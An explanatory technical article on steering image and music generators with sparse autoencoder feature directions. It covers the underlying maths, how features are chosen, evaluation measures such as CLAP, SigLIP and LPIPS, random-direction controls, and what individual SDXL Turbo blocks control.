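# Steering image and audio generators with sparse feature directions: what works and what is unreliable

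## What is a sparse feature direction, and how does it change a generated image or sound?

A sparse feature direction is a vector that researchers extract from a neural network's internal activity and use to change what the network generates. As an image or music generator runs, each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for every image patch, audio frame or token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a large set. Each feature is zero on most inputs and has its own direction in the space of activations. Adding or subtracting that direction during generation, a form of steering, changes the output without changing the generator's weights.

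The technique comes from work on language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its highest recorded value, the model identified itself as the bridge.

Steering is appealing for images and sound because it offers finer control than a prompt. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) notes that a user can ask a music generator for a fast rock song, but not for the same song with a slightly lower voice. Rewording the prompt produces a different piece.

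### From a prompt to a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model begins with random noise and turns it into a picture over a series of passes, the denoising steps. In each step a network takes the current noisy version and estimates the noise in it, and the next step starts from a slightly cleaner version. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved this process out of pixel space, where training a strong model often took hundreds of GPU days. In that design an autoencoder compresses pictures into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent. The denoising happens on the grid, and the autoencoder's decoder converts the final result to pixels. (This autoencoder is not an SAE. It compresses pictures, while an SAE expands activations into a longer code.)

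The prompt enters by another route. A text encoder converts it into a list of vectors, roughly one per word, and the denoising network consults them in its cross-attention layers. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the mechanism, each image position supplies a query, and the text vectors supply keys and values. The layer compares the query with all the keys and hands the position a weighted mix of the values:

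$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In this way, a patch where a horse is forming can draw heavily on the word "horse". The layer then adds its result to the patch's existing activation. Steering also adds a vector to activations, so it uses the same operation as the network's own layers.

In Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this kind, the denoising network is a U-Net, a stack of layers that shrinks the grid, processes it at its smallest size and enlarges it again. It has about 860 million parameters, compared with 123 million in the text encoder. Some newer models, such as FLUX, use a transformer instead. The number of denoising steps varies widely. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, recorded activations over 50 steps of Stable Diffusion, whereas Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, used SDXL Turbo, a fast model that needs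 one to four. Its U-Net takes in the text at 11 transformer blocks. The blocks they studied each hold a 16 × 16 grid of activations, so each block offers 256 places to intervene in a single denoising step.

### Music by diffusion or token by token

Most music generators since 2023 are either latent diffusion models or codec-token language models, to use the terms in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026). Music diffusion works much like image diffusion. The main difference is that the latent is a sequence of time frames rather than a grid of patches. Text still enters through cross-attention, and each activation belongs to one moment of the clip.

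The other family generates music as a language model generates text. MusicGen, which *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023) introduced, is a transformer that predicts audio tokens in order from a text prompt or a melody. The tokens come from an audio codec, a neural network that compresses a waveform into discrete codes and converts them back into sound. MusicGen's codec, EnCodec, represents each frame of about 20 milliseconds with four tokens. The first token stands for a vector that roughly matches the frame, taken from a learned list of vectors called a codebook. Each later token stands for a vector from another codebook that approximates the remaining difference.

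Each codebook has 1,024 entries, so each token takes 10 bits, according to *Large Language Models* (2024). At four tokens per frame and 50 frames per second, one second of music takes 2,000 bits. MusicGen can produce four tokens per step by using a delay pattern. At step *t*, it predicts the first token of frame *t*, the second token of frame *t* − 1, and so on, so the finer tokens can depend on the coarser ones for the same frame. A 30-second clip has 1,500 frames and the delay adds three steps, which gives the 1,503 decoding steps that Modrzejewski and colleagues count.

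A diffusion model works on the whole clip at every denoising step, so an intervention can act on all of it many times. A token model computes each moment once and uses each token it emits as input for the next, so an early change carries into everything that follows. Researchers can also train an SAE on the codec's activations.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron, meaning one of the numbers in an activation, often responds to several unrelated things, so inspecting such a network one neuron at a time mostly fails. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks on synthetic data and found that they can do this provided that each feature is rarely active. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that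 the overlap is tolerable because, when only a few features are active on any one input, most of the potential interference between them never happens. Superposition also means that each neuron, as one axis of the space, contributes to many feature directions.

Templeton and colleagues checked whether their SAE's features simply duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. In an automated test, 100 random features also scored as considerably easier to explain than 100 random neurons.

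All of this assumes that concepts correspond to directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. In word vectors, for example, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so one vector represents the change of gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent every feature as a direction, from a weak one, in which they represent some features this way. The strong version has known counterexamples. For instance, the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Adding a fixed vector moves every activation in the same direction, so it can't turn each day into the next.

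The weak version has not been refuted, but Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute it. In their view, a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, layer, feature definition and dataset. The feature definition made a large difference in a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were only 62–75% accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% accurate at identifying whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. Most of the evidence in the survey comes from language models, so linearity has to be shown separately for image and music models.

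### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE searches for such directions without being told what they stand for. The version that most work on images and music uses is the TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up to 16 million features on GPT-4. For an activation *x* it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

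The encoder subtracts a learned offset, $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$, and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per feature, which gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero, producing the sparse code *z*. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that feature's column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and adds up the results. That column is the feature's decoder direction, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. "Sparse" refers to the code, since a decoder direction usually has a nonzero number in every position.

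Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Earlier SAEs, including the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, used a penalty on the total size of the feature values instead of a TopK rule. That penalty needs tuning and also shrinks values that should stay large, whereas TopK sets the number of active features directly. Gao and colleagues add a second term to the loss to reduce the number of dead features, which stop activating during training. Up to 90% of features died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in the largest SAE trained with them.

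The SAEs for image and music models are far smaller. Surkov and colleagues ran SDXL Turbo on 1.5 million prompts, producing 384 million activations per block, and used 5,120 features with at most 160 active at once. Cywiński and Deja used 20,480 features and K = 32, and their two SAEs took about 28 and 59 hours to train on one graphics card. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained SAEs with up to 65,536 features on the large version of MusicGen, where each activation has 2,048 numbers (*Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*). An SAE for images treats every patch as a separate example and ignores its position, so one feature can respond to the same content anywhere in the frame.

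### A toy example

Take an activation with only two numbers, *x* = (1.5, 1.2), and a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder use the same three vectors, set the offset to zero and choose K = 1. The scores are 1.5, 1.2 and

$$0.6 \times 1.5 + 0.8 \times 1.2 = 1.86.$$

Only the third feature survives, and the decoder returns 1.86 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.116, 1.488). The reconstruction error is the part of the activation that this misses:

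$$x - \hat{x} = (1.5,\ 1.2) - (1.116,\ 1.488) = (0.384,\ -0.288).$$

The first two directions together could rebuild *x* exactly, but K = 1 allows only one. Raising K to 2 would not help with this encoder. It would keep the scores 1.86 and 1.5, and because the two directions overlap, the reconstruction would overshoot to (2.616, 1.488). A real SAE learns its encoder separately from its decoder and can correct for some of that overlap.

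The error in the toy example is about 6% of the activation's squared length, but in practice it is larger. Cywiński and Deja's SAEs left 18% of the variance unexplained at one block of Stable Diffusion and 20% at another. No feature represents whatever the generator stored in that remainder, such as fine texture or a rare object.

### Adding a direction or rewriting the code

The most direct intervention leaves the activation in place and adds a multiple of one decoder direction, $d_j$, to it:

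$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_j.$$

α is the steering strength, and a negative value suppresses the feature. Surkov and colleagues also use a mask, so a user can paint a region of the picture and add the feature only to those patches. Ordinary Stable Diffusion XL uses classifier-free guidance, which runs the network once with the prompt and once without it and exaggerates the difference. A direction added to both runs largely cancels out, so Surkov and colleagues add it to the run with the prompt and subtract it from the run without.

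A strength of 1 means different things in different papers because researchers scale the direction differently. Singh and colleagues add the direction while MusicGen generates its tokens. They multiply it by the highest value the feature reached on its strongest examples, so a strength of 1 matches that maximum. When Cywiński and Deja add style features to images, they multiply by the feature's average value on pictures in that style. Surkov and colleagues use the strength alone, without scaling it by the feature's value.

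The alternative works on the sparse code. It encodes the activation, changes one or more entries of *z* to give an edited code *z′*, decodes, and puts the result where the activation was:

$$x' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z' + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

This replaces the whole activation with the SAE's version of it, and the reconstruction error disappears along with the unwanted feature. In the toy example the two procedures give different answers for every edit, including no edit at all:

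| Edit to the third feature | Add or subtract the direction | Edit the code and decode |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 1.2) | (1.116, 1.488) |
| Remove it (subtract 1.86) | (0.384, −0.288) | (0, 0) |
| Raise it by 1 | (2.1, 2.0) | (1.716, 2.288) |

Each pair in the table differs by exactly the SAE's reconstruction error, (0.384, −0.288). The effect is clearest when the feature is removed, because subtracting its direction leaves only this error, while zeroing the feature and decoding leaves nothing.

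The effect of discarding the reconstruction error depends on the model. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE. Even though they had not edited any features, GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

There is a simple remedy, and Templeton and colleagues use it. They split the activation into reconstruction plus error, set the chosen feature to a fixed value, decode, and add the old error back. Written out, the offsets cancel:

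$$x' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z' + b_{\mathrm{pre}} + (x - \hat{x}) = x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z' - z).$$

Once the reconstruction error is added back, editing the code is equivalent to adding decoder directions. But setting a feature to a fixed value adds more of its direction where the feature was weak and less where it was already strong, while plain addition adds the same amount to every patch or token.

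Published descriptions sometimes disagree about which procedure a method follows. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) compare the two forms and list SAeUron among the methods that replace the activation with an edited reconstruction, with no error term. Cywiński and Deja write that SAeUron preserves the error, but their pseudocode adds back a difference between two sparse codes, which does not have the dimensions of an activation. The released code is worth checking before comparing results between the two papers.

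SAeUron multiplies the selected features by a negative number instead of zeroing them, which pushes the activation past the point where the feature is absent. With a factor of −1 and no error term, the toy activation would land at (−1.116, −1.488). Large negative factors can produce off-distribution activations, unlike any the generator computes in normal use. Templeton and colleagues found a related limit in a text model. They usually had to set a feature beyond its normal range to see an interesting effect, but at about 100 times its maximum the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

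### Dense directions, and why anyone would prefer sparse ones

Steering does not require an SAE. A simpler recipe collects activations from prompts with a concept and from matching prompts without it, averages each set and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}.$$

Staniszewski and colleagues build a dense direction for each musical concept from pairs of contrasting prompts, averaging over the time frames of each clip, and add it to the activation with a strength α. Their SAE vectors are sums of several decoder directions, and they add these vectors by the same formula, so the two methods differ only in how the vector is made.

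The mean difference picks up everything that separates the two sets of prompts. If the violin examples also happen to be slower than the others, the "violin" direction will also include some slowness. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) connects this problem to superposition, explaining that even when a concept has a clean direction, a limited sample can mix in other factors that occur alongside it. A sparse dictionary might separate violin from tempo because it is trained to describe each activation with a few reusable parts, but the loss doesn't guarantee that those parts match human concepts.

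The main argument for SAEs is that they need no list of concepts in advance. Researchers can build a dense direction only for a concept they thought to contrast, whereas an SAE learns its whole dictionary from unlabelled activations. Singh and colleagues apply SAEs to music for this reason, since labelled music data are scarce and listeners recognise many patterns they have no words for.

People can also inspect a feature before using it. Cywiński and Deja could display the patches where a feature was active, and when GPT-4o was shown these overlays for one feature, it described the feature as responding to the faces and ears of rabbits. A mean difference has no comparable breakdown into parts. An SAE's dictionary can also be reused for many concepts, and sometimes for more than one model. Surkov and colleagues trained their SAE on SDXL Turbo running in a single step, and its features also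 worked in the model's four-step mode and in the slower Stable Diffusion XL.

Early work on text models gave little evidence about whether sparse directions steer better than dense ones. Templeton and colleagues compared the two on seven concepts, making each dense vector from only a few examples. Both worked about equally well on two concepts, and only the SAE feature steered the model usefully on the other five. But they had chosen the seven because feature steering already worked on them, which biased the comparison in favor of features. They expected that dense vectors made from more data might do as well or better, and saw features as mainly useful for finding directions that nobody had thought to look for.

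Training the dictionary requires no labels, but a user who wants more violin still has to find the right feature among thousands. Singh and colleagues estimated the work for one large music SAE by assuming that about 1% of its 65,536 features were active. Playing ten ten-second examples of each active feature would take more than 18 hours, not including the time needed to decide what the features meant.

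## How is a feature chosen, and how is the result judged?

Researchers find the features for a concept either by describing every feature in advance and looking through the descriptions, or by starting from the concept and searching for features that match it.

### Describing features in advance

The usual way to describe a feature is to run the SAE over many images or clips, collect the examples where the feature is most active, and note what they have in common. For an image model, these examples are patches of images. A person can write the description, or a vision-language model can write descriptions for thousands of features.

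Either way, the description depends on the feature's strongest examples, which are a small part of its activity. These examples also show only what activates the feature, and a feature that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a misleading label for a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The feature's top examples were disclaimers in which the model contrasted itself with humans. Subtracting the feature's direction reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, as the label would suggest. But it also raised the share written in a collective "we" from 6% to 100%, which nothing in the top examples indicated.

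### Contrast scores

A contrast score starts from two sets of generations, one with the concept and one without it. Let $\mu_j^+$ be the average value of feature *j* in the first set and $\mu_j^-$ its average in the second. Cywiński and Deja compare the feature's share of all activity in each set:

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^+}{\sum_i \mu_i^+} - \frac{\mu_j^-}{\sum_i \mu_i^-}.$$

Staniszewski and colleagues adapt TF-IDF, a formula from document search that favours words common in one document and rare elsewhere:

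$$s_j = \mu_j^+ \,\log\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu_j^- + \epsilon}\right),$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. SDCV, a method for language models that *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) includes as a baseline, divides the difference between the two averages by the sum of the feature's variances in the two sets. This pushes erratic features down the ranking.

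The formulas can rank features differently. Suppose one feature averages 4 on violin clips and 2 on other clips, while another averages 1 and 0.1, and total activity is the same in both sets. The share formula ranks the first feature higher, because its difference is 2 against 0.9. The TF-IDF formula ranks the second higher, scoring the first at 4 × log 1.5 ≈ 1.6 and the second at 1 × log 11 ≈ 2.4, ignoring ε. The first feature might respond to all bowed strings and the second only to violins. Which one is more useful depends on what its direction does to the music, which neither formula measures.

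Like dense directions, contrast scores pick up anything else that differs between the two sets. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) reduces this problem in SDXL Turbo by outlining the object in each image with a segmentation model and computing the Cywiński–Deja score only on patches inside the outline, which excludes the background.

After ranking the features, researchers must choose how many to use. Baker keeps the smallest set, up to 64, that gives a simple classifier 95% of the accuracy it reaches with all features. Staniszewski and colleagues tried several set sizes on 20 held-out prompts and kept the best for each concept and layer. For piano, they used 5 features in one layer and 20 in the next. For mood, they used 500 in the first of these layers, about a tenth of its dictionary, and 10 in the second. People can inspect five features, but a sum of 500 is much harder to interpret, which removes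 much of the appeal of sparse directions.

Baker's method, ESSI, generates no images while searching for features, and takes about 28 trillion arithmetic operations per concept. Cywiński and Deja's search takes about 250 quadrillion because it generates images for many combinations of feature-set size and steering strength. Baker scored object removal by averaging how often a classifier no longer recognised the target object and how often it still recognised the others. Cywiński and Deja's search scored 0.960, compared with 0.833 for ESSI with its automatic strength and 0.911 when ESSI also searched for a strength by generating images. For inserting objects, the highest-scoring combination tested was ESSI's features with the strength from Cywiński and Deja's search.

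The average matters because a method can score well on either rate alone without being useful. It could remove the target perfectly by replacing every picture with noise, or preserve everything else by changing nothing.

Another option is to compare a source image with a target image, both generated, and pick the features that differ most, as Surkov and colleagues do in their benchmark RIEBench. This requires generating the target image before choosing a feature.

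### Searching with text

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user type the desired change instead. The method was tested on three image transformers: SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, which can produce a picture in one step, and SANA, the slower teacher model for SANA-Sprint.

The search uses SigLIP 2, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. Like the older CLIP, it maps a picture and a caption that describes it to nearby vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how well they match. A feature's decoder direction is in the image generator's activation space, so SigLIP 2 cannot compare it with text directly. D-Scope therefore compares the text with the patches that activate the feature.

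To build the index, Xu and colleagues generated 10,000 images with each one-step model and found each feature's strongest patch in every image. They kept the 64 strongest patches per feature, each from a different image. If $P_{ij}$ is one of these patches, $a_{ij}$ the feature's value there, $E_V$ the image encoder and ν the operation that scales a vector to length one, the feature's visual centroid is

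$$v_i = \nu\!\left(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,\nu\big(E_V(P_{ij})\big)\right).$$

The centroid is a weighted average of what the feature responds to. Features active in fewer than 64 images stay out of the index.

Direct retrieval encodes a phrase such as "red dress" and returns the feature whose centroid is closest. The trouble is that the match may come mostly from "dress", and a picture of a woman in a dress does not need more dress. Contrastive retrieval subtracts the part that should stay the same:

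$$r = \nu\big(t(\text{red dress}) - t(\text{dress})\big),$$

where *t* is the normalised output of the text encoder. If the original prompt specifies a green dress, the phrase to subtract is "green dress".

D-Scope then generates the picture again from the same prompt and noise, while adding the chosen direction to the patches that contain the object:

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat{u}.$$

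Here $h_{t,p}$ is the activation at denoising step *t* and patch *p*, and $\hat{u}$ is the decoder direction scaled to length one. The mask $M_p$ is 1 inside the object's outline and 0 elsewhere. $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at step *t*, which Xu and colleagues measured on 200 unmodified generations. With a steering strength ρ of 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation. Strengths defined this way are easier to compare than those on the scales described earlier.

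### Good reconstruction with hardly any features

Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs with 18,432 features each, covering two generators, five layers, three SAE types and five ways of preparing the input or initialising the offset. An SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still be nearly useless for this kind of search. One TopK SAE in an early layer of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features. Of 184 features sampled, about one was active in enough images to provide the required 64 patches.

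Starting the SAE's offset at the mean or median activation instead of zero brought more features into use. For the two SAE types that do not use TopK, this change made the searchable index 1.8 to 4.4 times larger and improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons. But on Nitro, excluding the three smallest indices, dictionaries with more searchable features tended to steer worse.

### One thousand small edits

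The steering benchmark has 100 target concepts with ten prompts each. The concepts cover colours, materials, patterns, details of appearance such as curly hair, and states such as an open umbrella. Half the prompts leave the attribute unspecified, and the other half specify a conflicting one.

Target gain is how much steering increases the SigLIP similarity between the requested phrase and a crop around the object. Xu and colleagues measure preservation with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activations they produce in an image-recognition network. They average this distance over the area outside the object, and a lower average means better preservation.

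One reference method generates a new picture from a rewritten prompt with the same starting noise. The other builds a dense direction for each case by averaging the new picture's activations over the object's region and subtracting the corresponding average for the source picture. It then applies this direction with the same mask and strengths as the SAE features. Table values are multiplied by 1,000, so a gain of 33.4 means cosine similarity rose by 0.0334.

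| Method | SANA-Sprint: gain | SANA-Sprint: outside change | Nitro: gain | Nitro: outside change | SANA: gain | SANA: outside change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 | 36.4 | 289.6 | 39.3 | 421.1 |
| Dense reference | 38.8 | 147.4 | 29.0 | 59.5 | 34.8 | 219.2 |
| Single feature, best dictionary | 33.4 | 165.6 | 22.6 | 54–55 | 30.0 | 242.0 |

A single feature achieved 86% of the dense direction's gain on SANA-Sprint, 78% on Nitro and 86% on SANA, although D-Scope had no access to the target picture. Contrastive retrieval produced a larger average gain than direct retrieval with every dictionary on every generator. It raised the average from 21.8 to 30.6 on SANA-Sprint and from 17.9 to 19.9 on Nitro. It reduced change in the surroundings for 14 of 15 dictionaries on Nitro but increased it for all 15 on SANA. Colours and patterns were easier to change than states and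 shapes.

### How much to make of 86%

The 86% comes from the best of 15 dictionaries, which Xu and colleagues identified using the same 1,000 cases that produced the score. Averaged over all 15, the ratio is 79% on SANA-Sprint, 69% on Nitro and 82% on SANA.

The choice of strength is a bigger problem. For every case and random seed, Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths and kept the picture with the highest target gain. They therefore used SigLIP 2 to choose the feature, choose the strength and score the result. Even if a direction had nothing to do with the request and its ten pictures scored slightly above or below the original by chance, the best of the ten would usually show a gain, so a positive average gain is weak evidence that a feature works.

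The dense direction also had ten attempts, so that comparison is fairer, but the ratio may still be inflated. For example, if chance added 10 points to both scores on SANA-Sprint, the underlying ratio would be 23.4 to 28.8, or 81%. The new prompt gained 37.9 with only one attempt, so comparing it with the other two puts it at a disadvantage.

Selecting for target gain alone also ignores damage to the rest of the image. With one feature for the red dress, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 did not increase the target gain but nearly doubled the change outside the dress.

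Comparing outside change between steering and the new prompt gives little evidence about sparse features, because much of the difference comes from the mask. Steering is applied only to patches inside the object, so patches outside it change only because the network's later layers exchange information between patches. The new prompt affects the whole picture from the start, so restricting it to the same region would be a fairer test. The dense direction used the same mask as the features, and on SANA-Sprint and SANA it achieved a larger gain with less outside change than the best single feature. On Nitro, the feature changed the surroundings slightly less but also achieved a smaller gain.

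D-Scope's strongest result is therefore the convenience of typing a phrase to find a direction that comes fairly close to one made from the finished target picture. The user can also look at the patches behind the phrase-based direction.

### Measures for music

For audio, the counterpart of CLIP is CLAP, which has an audio encoder and a text encoder. Its similarity score measures how well a clip matches a phrase such as "a song with violin". MuQ serves the same purpose but is specialised for music. LPAPS is the counterpart of LPIPS and measures the perceptual distance between two clips.

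Target gain and preservation usually conflict, because a stronger push adds more of the concept and changes more of everything else. Comparing two methods at a single strength can therefore favour either one. Staniszewski and colleagues avoid this by running each method at 31 strengths, from strong suppression to strong amplification, and measuring the area under the curve of target gain against preservation. If *a*(α) is the CLAP or MuQ similarity to the concept at strength α and *D*(α) is the LPAPS distance from the unsteered clip, then

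$$\Delta a(\alpha) = \mathrm{sign}(\alpha)\,\big(a(\alpha) - a(0)\big), \qquad p(\alpha) = D(\alpha_{\max}) - D(\alpha),$$

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^{P_{\max}} \Delta a(p)\,dp.$$

Because of the sign, successful suppression counts as a gain. The maximum strength, $\alpha_{\max}$, is the strength at which a method distorts the clip as much as switching to a different prompt would.

In an invented example, two methods both reach a gain of 0.15 at a distance of 0.4, their maximum. At a distance of 0.2, the first has already gained 0.10 and the second only 0.02. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.035 and 0.019. The first method scores higher because it adds most of the concept before doing much damage.

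This score uses every steering strength, so researchers cannot pick the one that gives the best result for each clip. But it depends on LPAPS being a sensible measure of damage. Staniszewski and colleagues checked this by replacing LPAPS with separate measures of harmony, rhythm, melody and structure, each paired once with CLAP and once with MuQ. Activation steering in a few selected layers still came first in seven of the eight comparisons.

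### Do the scores agree with people?

CLAP's similarity scores agree only weakly with listeners' ratings of individual clips. *Human-CLAP* (2025) compared the two for 2,405 pairs of sounds and captions. The rank correlation was about 0.28 for both versions of CLAP tested, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. *RELATE* (2025) describes a predictor trained on listeners' ratings that came closer to human judgement than either version of CLAP, especially for music.

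Staniszewski and colleagues report much higher figures from a different kind of test. They compared CLAP and MuQ with acoustic measurements: the brightness of the sound for mood, the rate of note onsets for tempo, and a voice classifier for the singer's gender. The correlations were at least 0.98 for mood and tempo. For vocal gender they were 0.97 with CLAP and 0.83 with MuQ.

These results can both be right, because Staniszewski and colleagues averaged over all the clips at each strength before computing the correlation, which removes most of the variation between clips. Any two quantities that rise steadily with strength will then correlate strongly. The test supports using CLAP to check whether a concept increases across many clips, but not to rank two individual clips or two methods with similar scores.

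Their listening study illustrates the second limitation. The SAE vector had the largest area under the curve with both MuQ and CLAP. But when 32 listeners rated how seamlessly each method introduced a concept, the dense direction in the same layers scored 3.32 out of 5 and the SAE vector 3.22. The difference is small and the study covered only three of the nine concepts, but the ratings don't support the SAE's lead in the automatic scores.

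Xu and colleagues collected no human ratings of their edited pictures, so it is unclear how large a SigLIP gain has to be before people notice the requested change, or whether LPIPS matches how people would judge the damage. The lack of ratings matters more because the use of SigLIP 2 is circular. A direction could raise the score through a quirk of the model without making the dress look redder.

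Many removal experiments use classifiers to judge the result, but a classifier can fail to recognise a style that is still present. Xu and colleagues found that a published classifier for painting styles recognised only about 10% of the styles in pictures from SANA-Sprint and Nitro. Using it without retraining would have made most styles seem to be gone before anyone removed them. Classifiers retrained on each generator's pictures reached 78% and 67%. The researchers then limited the experiment to ten styles that these classifiers recognised reliably.

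### Random directions of equal size

Adding any sufficiently long vector changes the output. To show that a feature's direction matters, researchers have to compare it with random directions of the same length, using the same mask and the same procedure for choosing the strength. If the random directions also improve the result, disturbing the model and selecting the strength can explain that much of the feature's gain.

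*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) demonstrates the method on language models. It draws five random vectors, scales each to the length of the steering vector, and applies them to the same prompts. The main standardised effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 across the five, so the choice of vector hardly mattered here, although a single draw could be misleading in other cases.

Random directions also damage a model's output, so a feature's effect should be compared with theirs rather than with zero. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested 50 random directions on Qwen3 1.7B, another small language model, and the variety of words in its answers fell to 65% of normal. They also subtracted the combined directions of three features, which changed the length and angle of the activations by about as much as the random directions did. In 7 of 72 answers, the model then kept the layout of a recipe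 or a set of instructions but filled it with meaningless codes. The random directions caused this failure in 6 of 2,400 answers. Since the changes were nearly equal in size, the difference must come from the directions.

Even so, beating random directions is a fairly weak test. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any direction the network uses, so it may have less effect than a real but irrelevant feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also tried five other sets of three features at the same strength. None produced the meaningless codes, but 8% to 54% of the resulting answers broke down in other ways, such as endless repetition.

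Xu and colleagues used an irrelevant-feature control in a separate experiment on removing painting styles. For each style they suppressed one feature, then repeated the test with the feature and settings for a different style. With one SANA-Sprint dictionary, the classifier stopped recognising the target style in 53.8% of pictures when they used the right feature and in 3.5% when they used the wrong one. The classifier also missed the style in 3.5% of unedited pictures, so the wrong feature had no measurable effect on average. Another dictionary achieved 89.0% suppression with the right feature but 49.5% with the wrong one, so much of its apparent success came from general damage to the pictures.

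The 1,000-case steering benchmark has no such control, and neither does the main comparison of music-steering methods by Staniszewski and colleagues. One could easily be added to D-Scope by replacing $\hat{u}$ with a random vector of length one, keeping the mask, and taking the best of the same ten strengths. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 33.4-point gain a random direction would also have achieved.

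## What can single features control in image models?

In published demonstrations, single features change colours, textures and small details in generated pictures, and a few change the whole scene. Most of this work uses SDXL Turbo, the fast U-Net model on which Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs. Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues reported in *HSpace Sparse Autoencoders* that changing one SAE feature at one denoising step could meaningfully alter a picture. Most published pictures show features the researchers picked, so they give little idea of how often a feature works.

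### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues switched off, one at a time, the 11 transformer blocks in SDXL Turbo that take the text prompt as input, then trained SAEs on the four that seemed to affect the pictures most. A later measurement over 20 prompts supports this choice. Switching off one of the four changed the picture by an average LPIPS distance of 0.35 to 0.52, compared with at most 0.28 for any of the other seven. Some of the U-Net's convolutional blocks, which these SAEs do not cover, had larger effects, up to 0.85.

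A transformer block computes an update for each patch and adds it to the activation that came in:

$$D^{\mathrm{out}}_{ij} = D^{\mathrm{in}}_{ij} + \Delta D_{ij},$$

where *i* and *j* are the patch's row and column. The SAE learns to rebuild only the update, $\Delta D_{ij}$, so each feature describes something that one particular block contributes. Adding a direction to the update changes the block's output by the same vector, so the steering formula stays as it was.

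Most pictures illustrating individual features come from an early set of SAEs with K = 10. These explained 74% of the variance in the first block's updates and 59% to 67% in the other three.

### What each block controls

SDXL users already called two of the four blocks the "composition" block and the "style" block. Surkov and colleagues call a third the "detail" block and are unsure what the fourth does. The table lists the blocks in the order the network runs them.

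| Block | Apparent role | Colour spread | Change inside the active area | Change outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition (down.2.1) | Layout and main contents | 86.2 | 128.9 | 105.6 |
| Middle (mid.0) | Unclear, subtle effects | 84.7 | 59.9 | 29.8 |
| Detail (up.0.0) | Local details | 86.3 | 88.6 | 37.1 |
| Style (up.0.1) | Colour and texture | 73.8 | 98.9 | 34.7 |

Colour spread is the average distance between the colours a feature responds to and that feature's average colour, on a scale up to 765. Pictures from random prompts have a spread of 90.7. Features in the style block are somewhat more selective about colour than the others.

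For the last two columns, Surkov and colleagues added ten times a feature's current value wherever it was active and measured the average change in pixel colour. With a style feature, the change outside the active area was about a third of the change inside. With a composition feature it was about four fifths, as one would expect if the feature rearranges the scene. (The caption of the original table labels the two numbers the other way round, but the text describes the detail and style features as acting more strongly inside.)

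They also looked at the nine most active features in each block for a single prompt, a request for a film still of a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. Subtracting composition features removed strings of lights, tents or people in the background. In the style block, subtracting one feature made part of the picture bluer, and adding it made that part more orange. Another feature gave the sloth less grey hair or more brown hair.

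In the detail block, six of the nine features changed what their strongest examples suggested they would, such as the buttons on the suit, the collar or the lower jaw. The other three did not, although two of them also had easily interpreted examples. This is the closest the study comes to a success rate for individual features, and it rests on one prompt and the researchers' own judgement. Features in the middle block often had clear examples too, such as the left side of a face or a person's chest, but changing these features hardly altered the picture.

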